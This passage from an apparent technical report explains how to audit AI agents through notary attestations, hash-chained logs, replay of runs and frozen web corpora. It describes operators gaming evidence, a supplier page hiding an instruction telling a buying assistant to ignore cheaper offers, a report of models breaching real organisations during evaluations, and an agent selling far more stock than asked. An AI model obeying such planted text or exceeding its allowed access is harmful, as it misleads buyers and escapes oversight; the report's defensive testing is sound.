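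The rival may not want to rely on any single notary. TLSNotary suggests collecting separate attestations from several independent notaries and accepting a result only if enough of them agree. Suppose the rule requires three out of five. A dishonest operator then has to corrupt three notaries. If each notary has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt is

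10 · 0.05³ · 0.95² + 5 · 0.05⁴ · 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single notary.

Requiring all five would make corruption even less likely to succeed, but one notary's outage would block the evidence. If each notary is online 99% of the time, all five are available for about 95% of fetches, while at least three are available for all but about 1 in 100,000.

These figures depend on the notaries failing independently. Five notaries that the operator pays, or that run the same faulty software in one data centre, may all fail together. In proxy mode, if the notaries are on different networks, an attacker also has to take over several routes.

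Each notary needs its own session, so in MPC mode the operator uploads about 150 MB per page. The website also receives five requests, and its responses may not match. Pages often contain timestamps or rotating advertisements, so the auditor should compare the extracted prices instead of hashes of the whole page. The operator should have to disclose all five attestations. Otherwise, if three show $19.20 and two show $17.90, it could disclose only the first three.

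This approach works only for calls that are safe to repeat. Zhang, Maram and colleagues advise that a query should usually have the same effect however often the client sends it. Repeating an order for 400 helmets, for example, could place the order more than once. Splitting one notary's role among several parties would avoid the repeated requests. Grigor and colleagues list such distributed notaries among the available options, but TLSNotary says they are not yet practical.

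### VET and a trading agent with evidence for its calls

Grigor and colleagues combined notaries and hardware proxies in VET, a framework for agents that call outside services. Its threat model assumes the operator is the adversary and may replace the model, alter its inputs or invent its outputs. A verifier checks the proof for each component in the agent's identity document, then checks that the components' data match, for example that the price a tool returned is the price in the model's next input. The combined evidence holds only against an adversary that every component proof can withstand, so one weak tool proof weakens the whole record.

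The team reports that notarised calls typically take less than three times as long as direct calls, but the overhead grows with the length of the session. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a short direct call took 1.8 seconds, the first notarised call took 2.5 seconds, and the 32nd took 6.6 seconds. Later calls are slower because each request to a language model repeats the entire conversation, and the notary has to process all of it. Averaged over the 32 calls, notarised calls took about 2.4 times as long as direct calls. For the fastest model in the test, the last notarised call took nearly eight times as long as a direct one. An operator can limit this growth by summarising older parts of the conversation.

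These results look much better than TLSNotary's benchmarks for MPC mode, even though both used TLSNotary. The VET tests ran in the cloud, with a fast connection to the notary and a round trip of five milliseconds. The team also prepared the next connection while the current call was running, which cut the setup time in a six-message session from 9.8 seconds to 1.5. An operator with its own servers would probably get results closer to VET's than to those for home connections.

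The team tested the framework on its trading agent, VeriTrade. The agent reads cryptocurrency prices and prediction-market data through a hardware proxy, because this data is public and a leak would do no harm. Its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 carry an access key and may contain private instructions, so they go through a notary. A notarised decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds through the hardware proxy. The team considered the extra 1.6 seconds acceptable in return for secrecy, since the agent trades only periodically. VeriTrade publishes the evidence with each trade, so anyone can check that the declared model made the decision using the declared sources.

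This evidence depends on outside services behaving as specified and not colluding with the operator, and it covers only the results that the operator delivers. VET also doesn't protect against replay, so an operator could present an old proof as new. The VET paper suggests adding cryptographic timestamps or public random values that nobody could have known earlier.

For the procurement assistant, a hardware proxy would suit the currency service and a notary would suit a supplier's site that requires a login. If the assistant's model runs on another company's servers, the operator can also notarise calls to the model.

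### What a genuine response leaves open

Even perfect evidence that the rival's server sent $19.20 doesn't show that the rival would sell a helmet at that price. The page could contain a typing error, or the helmets could be out of stock. An auditor who needs to know whether the price was accurate has to compare it with another source, such as a written quotation.

The evidence also doesn't show that another visitor would have received the same page, since sites can vary their content by visitor. For example, one of DECO's test applications lets a shopper prove the price a site charged them, to support a complaint about price discrimination when other shoppers may have seen a lower price.

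An operator can also fetch the page repeatedly and keep the version it likes. Suppose the contract price is $18.50 and the rival is testing two prices, with each visit equally likely to show $17.90 or $19.20. An operator that wants to favour the existing supplier can reload the page until $19.20 appears. Five visits give it a 97% chance of seeing that price at least once (1 − 0.5⁵), and the notary's attestation for that visit will be genuine. Adding notaries doesn't solve the problem if the operator can repeat the whole round and hide the earlier rounds.

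### Committing to a sequence of requests

The operator can limit selective fetching by committing to each request before it sees the response, and by accounting for every request afterwards. One way to do this for the rival's page is as follows:

1. Before deployment, the operator publishes a rule that each question allows one visit to each supplier's page and that the first complete response counts. The rule also names the notary and permits one retry if the connection fails.
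2. When a buyer asks a question, the buyer's software gives it a number. Before connecting, the operator sends the notary a commitment to the question number and the exact request.
3. The notary assigns the next serial number to the session. It signs the number together with the operator's commitment, and later signs the outcome, even if the session failed.
4. Each evening, the operator publishes a Merkle root over all the day's sessions, and the notary publishes the last serial number it issued. The operator can also enter each number in the hash-chained transcript of the run.

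If the operator reloads the page five times for one question, the log will contain five sessions with that question number. If the operator leaves out four of them, the serial numbers will have gaps. It could try to hide the extra visits by logging them under invented questions, but the auditor can compare the question numbers with the buyers' own records. The operator's chance of getting $19.20 then falls back to 50%, the same as an honest operator's.

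If a currency service signs its own responses, the client can ask it to include a nonce, a value used only once, in the signature, as Backman and colleagues describe. If the buyer's software chooses a new nonce for each question, the operator can't reuse yesterday's signed rate. But the service may sign several responses with the same nonce, so it also has to number them or refuse repeated nonces.

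The log doesn't cover the operator's visits outside the notary, so the operator could watch the rival's page over an ordinary connection and start the official session just after the price rises. The rule can limit this by requiring the session to start within, say, ten seconds of the buyer's question.

The operator can also abuse the permitted retry. In proxy mode it can read the page before proving anything to the notary, so it could see $17.90, drop the connection and report a failure. With one retry, its chance of getting $19.20 rises from 50% to 75%. The notary relays the encrypted traffic, so it can record whether the full response had arrived. If it had, the auditor should count the missing proof as a refusal.

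## Recording an agent's run and replaying it

The notary's log records that the operator opened the rival's page in response to a buyer's question, but not which part of the page the model read or what the assistant did next. If the buyer asks in June why the assistant recommended the rival one Monday in March, the auditor needs a record of the whole run.

### What a usable record contains

Grigor and colleagues define an agent's execution trace as a sequence of steps. In step j, the model writes an output y_j and makes a set of tool calls T_j. Each call consists of a tool t, an input x and a result r:

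τ = ((y₀, T₀), (y₁, T₁), …, (yₙ, Tₙ)),  where T_j = {(t₁, x₁, r₁), (t₂, x₂, r₂), …}

To interpret this sequence later, the auditor also needs to know the conditions of the run. The entry for Monday's visit to the rival's page might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```
run 48213, entry 5     Monday 10:42:07 UTC
call                   open_page, address of the rival's helmet page
full response          50 kB                       commitment  a3c9...
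text given to model    characters 1 to 8,000       commitment  71fe...
model                  temperature 0.2, seed 417   weights     5d20...
prompt and tools       version 31                  hash        c8b4...
index                  snapshot no. 214            root        9f07...
notary session         no. 90311
previous entry                                     hash        0be7...
```

The operator stores the texts behind the two commitments separately. It needs both because the software around the model often shortens a page before passing it on. If the software cut the page at character 8,000 and the price came after that, the page contained the price but the model never received it. A web address alone would not recover the original text on Thursday, when the same page shows $19.20. A passage number from the internal index works only while the operator still has that snapshot of the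 index.

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a log of prompts and responses from a trace of the tool calls with their arguments and results, and considers both necessary for agents. A log can easily omit the arguments. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a draft internet standard for agent identity requires a log to name the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A log that recorded only the action would show that the assistant placed an order, but not whether it ordered 40 helmets or 400.

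The operator should also copy the settings from the request it actually sent. In the experiments in *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), the logs listed a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, but the requests omitted it, so the provider's default applied. The same software filled in a standard decision whenever it couldn't find one in the model's text, and the logs didn't distinguish these from real decisions. The operator should therefore keep the model's raw output alongside whatever the software extracted from it, and record failed attempts separately from retries.

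### Chaining the entries

To make later edits detectable, the operator hashes each entry e_i together with the hash of the entry before it:

h_i = Hash(h_{i−1}, e_i)

The toy hash from the Merkle tree example shows the effect. Suppose a run has three entries containing the numbers 12, 7 and 30, with leaf hashes 63, 38 and 52. The operator starts from 0 and combines each result a with the next leaf hash b by taking the remainder when 2a + 3b + 1 is divided by 101. This gives 89, 91 and 36. If the operator later changes the 7 to a 9, the second leaf hash becomes 48 and the results become 89, 20 and 96. Anyone who saved the original final value of 36 can detect the change by comparing it with the new one.

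If nobody saved it, the operator can recompute the chain and present 96 as the original. Kodathala (2026) describes an authorisation gateway with a chained log in *aiAuthZ*, and acknowledges that someone with full access could rewrite the whole database undetected unless an outside party holds the latest hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise notes that a log kept in the operator's own domain doesn't remove the need to trust the operator.

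An operator that publishes the latest hash every evening can rewrite the day's entries until then. Publishing every ten minutes leaves less time for this and takes only 144 hashes a day, or 4.6 kB. The assistant could also send the buyer the run's final hash with the answer, so the buyer has a copy from the start.

### An unbroken chain of false entries

Like any other commitment, the chain locks in what the operator wrote, even if it was false when written. It also can't reveal that the operator dropped an entry before hashing. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a chained recorder for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because the recorder can protect only the events that reach it.

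Zhao proves that no check of such a log can fill this gap. In one version of Monday, the assistant made three calls, all permitted. In another, it also made a fourth, forbidden call, which the operator left out of the log. The logs are identical, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases. Either "all calls were permitted" or "some call was forbidden" would be wrong in one of them, so the auditor can only call the question undecidable. Signatures and published hashes don't change this, because they cover only the entries the operator submitted.

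The software that runs an agent, called the harness, usually writes the only record of the run. *Hearsay* (2026) found this in all sixteen frameworks it examined. The best reader in its tests noticed only half of the alterations the researchers made to records. According to Zhao, a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

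A supplier's order book could serve as the second record for the procurement assistant. An order that is in the book but not in the transcript points to an omission, and one that is only in the transcript may be invented. The notary's numbered sessions serve as this record for web pages.

### Running Monday's question again

With a good record, the auditor can replay the run, which means running the system again with the recorded tool outputs instead of live ones. Khatchadourian contrasts this with a live rerun, where the tools are called again and a difference from the original run may come from either the agent or the world.

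The simplest replay also reuses the model's recorded outputs. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) replayed six short recorded incidents this way 20 times and found no differences. Their test agents used a simulated model. Even with a real model, this kind of replay makes no model calls, so it tests only the code between them. It could show that the assistant's software multiplied the price by the exchange rate correctly, but not that the model would choose the same supplier again.

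To test that, the auditor has to run the model, which may produce different output from the same input. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) attributes this partly to hosted services processing requests in batches of varying size, which changes how the arithmetic is rounded even at temperature zero. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed replayed exactly.

The recorded outputs are useful only while the new run makes the same calls. Suppose each step repeats with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that a 20-step run stays on the record to the end is

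0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or 36%. To raise this to 90%, each step would have to repeat about 99.5% of the time. Real steps vary more than this, since an assistant may reliably open the first search result but word its search differently every time.

The final answer can hide such departures. Khatchadourian ran Claude Sonnet 4 three times on each of 50 synthetic data-quality cases. It reached the same decision all three times on 84% of the cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, all three runs quarantined a record with a negative trade price, but only the first called the tool that escalates the problem to a human. The comparison covered only tool names, so including arguments could only have lowered the 26%.

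### When the new run leaves the record

Suppose the assistant searched for "safety helmet price" on Monday but searches for "cheap safety helmets" in the replay. The record contains no result for the second query, so the replay needs a rule for calls that weren't recorded.

The recorder in *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) ends a replay with an error if it diverges from the recording at any point. Chronicle is less strict. It returns each tool's recorded outputs in order, so the third call to a tool gets the third output, and it stops if the number of calls differs. Chawla and Koul acknowledge that this misses calls that occur in a different order, so an auditor should also compare the order and arguments of the calls.

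When a call has no exact match in the recording, a replay system can return the nearest recorded answer. *CacheRL* (2026), a method for training agents on stored tool results, found an exact match for half of its calls. For the rest, it looked for a similar call, and if there was none, it returned any stored result from the same tool. This always lets the run continue, but a search for gloves might return a page about helmets.

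When an agent makes a call that isn't in the record, a replay system can also have another model generate the tool's response. In *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of travel-planning agents, some calls failed to match any recorded call because of differences as small as the precision of a map coordinate. A model then wrote a plausible response based on the eight most similar recorded calls. The benchmark logs these responses separately, so invented data never mixes with the real record.

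Finally, the replay can make a live call, as *WeAgent-MMSearch* (2026) does when a search isn't in its store. Live calls may be frequent. *PreAct* (2026) reports that an agent replaying recorded actions on websites found no match 50% to 67% of the time, even though it was repeating the same tasks, and then had to run in full again.

If the replay fetched the helmet price with a live call on Thursday, it would combine Thursday's price of $19.20 with Monday's recorded rate of 0.90. The assistant would then report a rival total of €6,912, which was wrong on both days.

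| Rule | What the model receives for the new search | What the rest of the run tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Nothing | Nothing further, but the auditor learns where the run departed |
| Nearest recorded answer | Monday's results for the old query | Behaviour on genuine text that may not fit the question |
| Simulated tool | Results written by another model | Behaviour on plausible but invented text |
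| Live call | Today's results | Behaviour on a mixture of old and new data |

In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined several of these rules, using recorded responses from 240 MCP servers. They tested 16 versions of a model on tasks built from the recordings and tracked the outcomes of 124,765 tool calls. Of these, 33.1% matched a recorded call exactly, and another 18.4% received a recorded response because a second model judged the calls equivalent. The second model invented a response for 13.8% and refused 34.7%. About a fifth of the responses that reached the tested models were therefore invented. These were fresh attempts at the tasks, so a replay of a particular run might match more often.

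An auditor who wants to know whether the old findings still hold should stop each replay at its first departure from the recording and report how many runs departed. The other rules for handling departures suit an engineer exploring how the assistant behaves, provided the new transcript marks every substituted response.

An engineer can also test a repair by deliberately replaying only part of the record and running new code for the rest. In one of Chawla and Koul's incidents, an agent was asked to sell about $1,000 of stock but sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. They replayed the model's recorded request through the trading tool's new code, which blocked the sale. If they had also reused the tool's recorded output, the replay would have shown the bad trade whether or not anyone had fixed the code.

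### Calls that change something

Repeating a purchase order during a replay would buy the helmets twice, so the replay should return the recorded receipt instead. If the engineer needs to run the tool again, Chawla and Koul recommend using a sandbox, an isolated copy where the call can do no harm.

Recorded answers also depend on the orders placed before them. If the assistant checks the stock, orders 400 helmets and checks again, the same stock query returns 1,000 the first time and 600 the second. A replay that looks up answers by query alone could return either number. *TVCACHE* (2026) avoids this by reusing a stored result only if the same state-changing calls came before it.

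Even a matching transcript doesn't guarantee the same result in the world. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a test environment with simulated email, phone and music apps. They counted a run as reproduced if the printed output, database changes and test results all matched. They reproduced 42 runs, or 68 when they reset the random-number generator before every step.

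Most of the mismatches were harmless. In 25 runs, the replay stopped because the text giving a login token's expiry time was different, and 24 of these ended with the correct database when the researchers let them continue. But four other runs printed exactly the expected output and stored different data. In a separate test, Liu and Lu sent the same password-reset request from two reconstructions of one run. Both returned the same response but stored different data until they used the same random seed. A sandbox for the purchase-order tool should therefore restore the random-number generator along with the database.

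### Repeating 147 calls on a fixed corpus

Replay is easier when the tools only read and the data stay fixed. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) had an agent look for defects in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a large collection of web text. The agent could query the 26.5 million documents but not change them, and the software logged every call.

The researchers then repeated the 147 logged calls that only read data and should have been deterministic. Of these, 139 (94.6%) returned byte-for-byte identical results and five returned the same rows in a different order, so 144 (98.0%) returned the same rows in total. The other three results came from queries that limited the number of rows when several tied for last place, so the database could return any of the tied rows. The team has since added a tie-breaking rule to its own statistics tool, but it can't impose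 one on queries the agent writes.

This replay involved no model, so it measures only how consistently the tools repeat their outputs. If calls differed independently and at the same rate, a run of 20 such calls would be identical byte for byte 33% of the time and would return the same rows 66% of the time. Where row order carries no meaning, an operator can avoid many false alarms by sorting the rows before hashing them. The operator should keep search results in their original order, because the order can affect the model's answer.

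### Storing 10 GB a day

Web pages take up most of the space in the record. If the assistant reads 20 pages of 50 kB for each question, the record grows by 1 MB per question. At 10,000 questions a day, that is 10 GB a day, or 3.65 TB a year. At, say, two cents per gigabyte per month, a full year's records would cost $73 a month to keep. The other fields would add only about 0.3 GB a day, assuming 20 entries per question at 1.44 KB each, the most Chronicle needed per entry for its small test agents.

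Saving every prompt in full can greatly increase the storage needed, because the model rereads the whole transcript at each step. If it opens the 20 pages one at a time, the first prompt contains one page, the second contains two, and the last contains all 20, which adds up to 210 copies of a page, or 105 GB a day. Storing each text once is enough if the operator also records which texts each prompt contained, in what order, and where the software cut them.

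Many buyers will also open the same pages. If only a tenth of the 200,000 pages fetched each day are distinct, storing each version once reduces daily storage from 10 GB to 1 GB.

### Records the operator may not be allowed to keep

Keeping a complete record may breach a contract or the law, so the operator should find out what it can keep before deploying the assistant. It should check whether the search provider's terms let it store results and show them to an outside auditor, and how long it may keep them. If the terms allowed storage for only 30 days, an auditor who arrived in June could not read March's results and would have to sample results every month. The operator may be able to negotiate an exception for audits or choose another provider.

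The pages usually belong to someone else, and permission to read a page doesn't necessarily include permission to copy it, keep it for years or pass it on. The operator can reduce the copyright risk by publishing only hashes and letting auditors inspect the text on its own systems, but its lawyers need to confirm that local law allows even that.

Pages and questions can also contain personal data, such as the name and phone number of a supplier's sales contact. Data-protection law may require the operator to delete such details after a time or at the person's request, even if another law requires it to keep logs. Some recorders, including Chronicle, remove sensitive values before storing anything, but the auditor then can't see exactly what the model read, and a replay with placeholders may turn out differently.

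The operator can instead keep the text and make it erasable with a random value ρ_i, called a salt, as it does for passages in the index. The chain then contains only the commitment to each text:

c_i = Hash(ρ_i, text_i)  and  h_i = Hash(h_{i−1}, c_i, other fields)

The chain stays intact after the operator deletes text_i and ρ_i, because c_i remains and anyone can still recompute every h_i. Kodathala's gateway achieves something similar by clearing an entry's encrypted contents and leaving the entry in place.

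Storing each page only once can undo the salt's protection. Systems that remove duplicates often file each text under its unsalted hash, which anyone with access could use to check guesses about the text after it is deleted. The operator should file texts under random identifiers, and delete any unsalted hashes along with the text.

Erasing one entry may also leave copies of the sales contact's phone number in others, because the model may have repeated it in a later search or in its answer to the buyer. Once the operator has erased all of these entries, a replay of the run has to stop at the first erased entry.

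## Testing an agent on a frozen copy of the web

A frozen corpus is a fixed set of saved web pages, with its own search tool, that the agent uses in place of the live web. It can answer any search and will give the same results a year later, so an auditor can try new questions or run next year's model on this year's test. A replay doesn't allow this because it can only return responses that the original run received, and it fails when the agent words a search differently.

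### Collecting pages and adding distractors

To measure how often the procurement assistant finds the cheapest supplier, the auditor writes the questions, works out the answers and saves the pages that support them. Each question needs a date, because €6,444 was the right total for the rival's helmets on Monday but not on Thursday. The auditor also has to tell the assistant that it is Monday and give it Monday's exchange rate.

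An auditor should expect to drop many questions while building the frozen copy. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) started from 1,266 difficult questions that had answers but no supporting pages. The team used OpenAI's o3 model to search for evidence, which 14 student annotators then spent over 400 hours checking. The team dropped 124 questions because the model gave no usable evidence, 137 because they couldn't save a page the answer depended on, and 175 at the human check. That left 830, or about two thirds. At that rate, an auditor who wants 300 questions should write about 460. Pages that block automated visitors will also be underrepresented, because they are harder to save.

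A corpus with only the right pages would make the test too easy, so Chen and colleagues added distractors. To find them, they split each question into about seven simpler searches and saved up to 100 Google results for each search. The final corpus has 100,195 documents, averaging 6 evidence documents and 76 distractors per question.

*DR³-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) further divides the wrong pages into distractors, which are on topic but outdated, one-sided or inaccurate, and noise, which comes from searches that lead away from the answer. For the helmet question, a page with last year's price would be a distractor and a page about gloves would be noise. Each of the 100 tasks has its own sealed set of pages in five sizes, and every size includes all the supporting pages. If an agent does worse on a larger set, the auditor knows the cause is the extra pages rather than missing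 evidence.

### Sealing the test

The auditor then holds the search tool constant, including its ranking method, the number of results and how much of each page the agent sees. Chen and colleagues returned five results per search and cut each document after 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). For 13.5% of the questions, this cut removed the answer from every document that contained it.

The auditor records hashes of the pages and the search structure in a manifest, as for the internal index. Before the test, the auditor publishes only a commitment to the questions, answers and scoring rules, so that the operator can't tune the assistant to the questions. The auditor opens the commitment after the test. The operator should commit to the model before seeing any of this material.

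During the test, the agent must have no way to reach the live web. *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) describes a suitable closed-corpus setup, which switches off the tools for fetching live pages and files and limits the page-visiting tool to saved text that a search in the same run has returned. An agent that can run code could still connect without these tools, so the auditor should also block outgoing connections at the network level. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during evaluations, which is a strong reason to isolate any agent test from the live internet.

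The person or model scoring the answers needs the saved pages too. If the assistant cites the rival's page and the scorer opens the live version on Thursday, a correct quotation of $17.90 will look invented. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) provides a service that returns the archived text for any web address in its corpus.

### From 465 pages to 553 million

DeepResearchGym uses two public collections, neither built for a particular test. One is the English part of ClueWeb22-B, about 87 million frequently visited pages from 2022. The other is a late-2024 snapshot of over 180 million documents from FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web text. DeepResearchGym searches them with an embedding model and an approximate nearest-neighbour index.

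In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue that a small corpus built around its own questions is a limited test of whether a method works elsewhere. They took questions from four existing benchmarks and checked which ones could be answered from ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million documents assembled for training language models. The final set includes only 80 of the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, some of them reworded. The search index takes up 559 GB, so it fits on an ordinary server.

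FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research, stores pages separately for each task. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) began with 89 tasks, such as finding the original source of a claim or compiling a dataset. About 40% of them came from client work. FutureSearch now lists 169 tasks, with 10,000 to 100,000 stored pages each.

Its search tool, RetroSearch, freezes the pages but not their ranking. It sends each query to a live Google search service and removes any result whose page it has not archived. A language model then writes new snippets from the archived text. If 30 new helmet shops appear above the rival in Google's results next year, the rival may drop off the list even though its page is still in the archive. The queries also leave the test environment, which may matter if they reveal a planned purchase.

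| Benchmark | Saved pages | Tasks | Is the ranking frozen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR³-Eval, Xie and colleagues | 465.5 per task on average, at the largest size | 100 | Yes, if the embedding model stays the same |
| BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues | 100,195 | 830 | Yes |
| Deep Research Bench, FutureSearch | 10,000 to 100,000 per task | 169 | No |
| DeepResearchGym, Ning and colleagues | About 87 million, or over 180 million | 1,000 in the published comparison | Yes |
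| CMASS, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues | 553 million | 423 | Yes |

RetroSearch gives up some repeatability for results that resemble a real Google search, so scores from different test dates may not be fully comparable. FutureSearch adds new models to the RetroSearch leaderboard as they come out. Epoch AI, which republishes the scores, explains that they run from 0 to 1 and that the scoring method varies by task. Some tasks, for example, are scored by the share of correct items found. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.553, GPT-5.5 had 0.540 and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 had 0.502, all at high effort. Changes in Google's ranking between test dates could account for part of these small gaps.

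### Changing only the search tool

On a frozen corpus, an auditor can change the search tool and keep everything else the same. Chen and colleagues did this with BM25, a standard keyword method that gives more weight to rare words, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an embedding model. The models date from 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the size of the effect is still informative.

| Model | Correct with BM25 | Correct with embeddings |
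|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 with keyword search but came last of the five models tested with embedding search. An operator choosing between these models could therefore pick the wrong one if the test used a different kind of search from the deployed assistant.

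Letting GPT-4.1 open whole documents instead of only their first 512 tokens raised its score from 35.4% to 43.6%. When given all the supporting documents without having to search, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, so most of its failures in the ordinary test came from not finding the evidence. This was also true of a much newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in CMASS. It missed 34 of the 423 questions when it searched for itself, and supplying the documents fixed 32 of them.

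Results also depend on how the agent reaches the pages. In *AgentWebBench* (Zhong, Shen and Xiong, 2026), agents searched 18.4 million ClueWeb22-B documents either through one central index or by querying the search agents of 100 separate websites. The central index generally gave better results, but the gap narrowed with larger models, and querying the websites' agents sometimes worked better for short factual questions. If a supplier makes its catalogue available only through its own agent, an assistant's score on a central index may no longer reflect how well it finds that supplier's prices.

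### Frozen and live results side by side

Ning and colleagues ran five research systems on 1,000 real search queries, once with each system's usual commercial search service and once with the frozen ClueWeb22-B index. A language model scored each report out of 100 for the percentage of key points it covered and for how well its citations supported its claims.

| System | Key points, live | Key points, frozen | Citation support, live | Citation support, frozen |
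|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | 60.6 | 64.7 | 89.1 | 85.4 |
| HuggingFace-DeepSearch | 33.0 | 35.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| OpenDeepSearch | 32.9 | 42.8 | 85.9 | 81.3 |
| Search-o1 | 28.9 | 29.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Search-R1 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |

The systems ranked in mostly the same order on the frozen index as with live search. OpenDeepSearch and HuggingFace-DeepSearch scored almost the same on key points with live search, but OpenDeepSearch led by 7.6 points on the frozen index. The systems with near-zero citation scores don't produce proper citations.

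Four of the five systems covered more key points with frozen search, but this doesn't show that freezing the web improves research. The researchers extracted the key points from pages that users had clicked on, according to ClueWeb22 click data, so the frozen index probably contained many of those pages. The comparison also changed the search engine, the collection and the age of the pages at once.

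Scores for individual questions matched less closely between the frozen and live web than the averages did. For the stronger systems, key-point scores for each question correlated moderately to highly between the two settings. Citation scores correlated least, because different search results lead a system to make different claims and cite different pages. An auditor can therefore use a frozen test to compare systems, but the assistant may handle a particular question differently on the live web.

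In the other direct comparison, Bosse and colleagues report that agents using RetroSearch "perform comparably" to agents on the live web. That is less surprising than it would be for DeepResearchGym, because RetroSearch keeps Google's ranking and changes only the pages the results link to. The team also tested 11 commercial research tools on the live web, but ran each task only once on each tool, according to *a guide for llm assisted web research*, a post about the benchmark. FutureSearch doesn't include these tools in its continuing frozen tests, so their scores don't show how freezing affects a given system.

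Two comparisons, both with systems from 2025, are too few to predict the gap for the procurement assistant. The auditor can measure it by running all 300 questions with both live and frozen search on the day the pages are saved, when the live web has had little time to change. Because of the isolation problem, the live runs should use a restricted set of read-only tools. Suppose the assistant answers 25 questions correctly only with live search and 15 only with frozen search. Live search is then ahead by 10 questions, or 3.3 percentage points. The standard error is the square root of 40, about 6.3 questions, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to 7.5 points.

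### How large the corpus has to be

More pages give a search tool more chances to return the wrong one. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) added 900,000 long educational articles to the BrowseComp-Plus corpus, bringing it to a million documents, and every method's score fell. A search agent based on BM25 fell from 77% to 69%. The best of the new methods fell from 84% to 79%, still ten points above the BM25 agent.

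Chen and colleagues had earlier expanded the same corpus to 9.8 million documents. They concluded that 100,000 documents were enough to compare systems, but they tested only two weak models. With the larger corpus, the score of one of them, Qwen3-32B, fell from 10.4% to 7.1% using embeddings. Its score rose from 3.5% to 5.4% using BM25, a keyword method, perhaps because a larger collection gives a more accurate estimate of which words are rare.

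A small corpus may be enough to rank systems but may overstate how well they will do on the web. Some researchers now use corpora of several sizes. *CORE* (2026) tests agents on the original BrowseComp-Plus pages, on English Wikipedia as of 1 November 2023 and on ClimbMix, with the same tools and scoring rules on all three. For the procurement assistant, the auditor could start with the 200 suppliers' catalogues and keep adding unrelated shops until the score stops falling.

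A test with few questions gives an imprecise estimate of accuracy, however many documents the agent can search. In CMASS, GPT-6.1 Sol searched a corpus of 553 million documents and correctly answered 85.0% of the 80 questions from BrowseComp-Plus in a single run. Its long-run accuracy on similar questions could be anywhere from about 76% to 91%.

### How recent the pages have to be

An old corpus contains nothing about recent events, a limit that Ning and colleagues acknowledge in their own collections. An assistant tested on pages from 2022 could score well and still mishandle a supplier's bankruptcy last week, because the test contained nothing like it.

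The model may also be able to answer the questions from memory, which is a harder problem to notice. Without search, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 52.5% of those 80 questions correctly. On the questions from HotpotQA, an older benchmark based on Wikipedia, it scored 89.7% from memory and 94.6% with search. An operator could break the search tool completely, and the score on such a test would fall by only about five points. Bosse and colleagues therefore run each task once without tools as a control, and an auditor should do the same.

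Forecasting questions avoid this because they are about events that happened after the pages were saved. FutureSearch built a test of 2,386 such questions, with starting dates in late April and May 2026, and had agents research them in a frozen corpus. On the yes-or-no questions, Claude Opus 5 had an average squared error of 0.116 and GPT-6 Astra had 0.137, while answering "50%" every time would give 0.25. Opus 5 ran at a very high effort setting and Astra at a low one, so the gap may not reflect a difference between the models.

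Opus 5's training data extends to May 2026, so FutureSearch checked whether the model had seen any outcomes. It asked the model about five events from that month, such as the winner of the Eurovision Song Contest, and got no correct answers. The model's advantage over other models also wasn't larger on questions closest to the end of its training data. FutureSearch still can't rule out that fresher knowledge of the news helped the model search better.

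Some researchers put a date limit on the search instead of saving pages. In *Explore Before Committing* (2026), the search tool returns only information available before a question's cutoff date. This keeps out later news, but the auditor has no fixed collection to hash, and the search company can still change its ranking. A page first published before the cutoff may also have been edited after it.

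### Pages written to mislead

The distractors in these corpora are mostly ordinary pages that happen to be wrong or irrelevant. A supplier could write a page to fool buyers' AI assistants, for instance by including invisible text that tells the assistant to ignore cheaper offers. A corpus saved before anyone tried this won't contain such pages, so a high score on it isn't evidence that an assistant would resist them.

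The auditor can test a hidden instruction by inserting it into a copy of the rival's saved page, then running the same questions with and without the altered copy. If the assistant recommends the rival for 12 more questions out of 300 when the altered copy is present, and repeated runs without it vary by only one or two, the instruction is probably working. The auditor should record altered pages in a separate manifest so that nobody mistakes them for real ones. This test covers only the tricks the auditor thought of, whereas a real attacker can keep trying until one works on the deployed assistant.

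### Websites simulated from a fixed seed

Saved pages also can't respond to the agent. A copy of a shop's order form has no server behind it, so the agent can read the form but not buy anything. Researchers build their own working websites to test actions.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) presents ten sites modelled on real ones, including shops and mail services, with 1,800 tasks. A program generates the items on a site to fit each task and guarantees that exactly one meets all the requirements. It can also plant near misses. For example, two helmets might have the same name and price in the search results, while only one has the required delivery terms on its own page.

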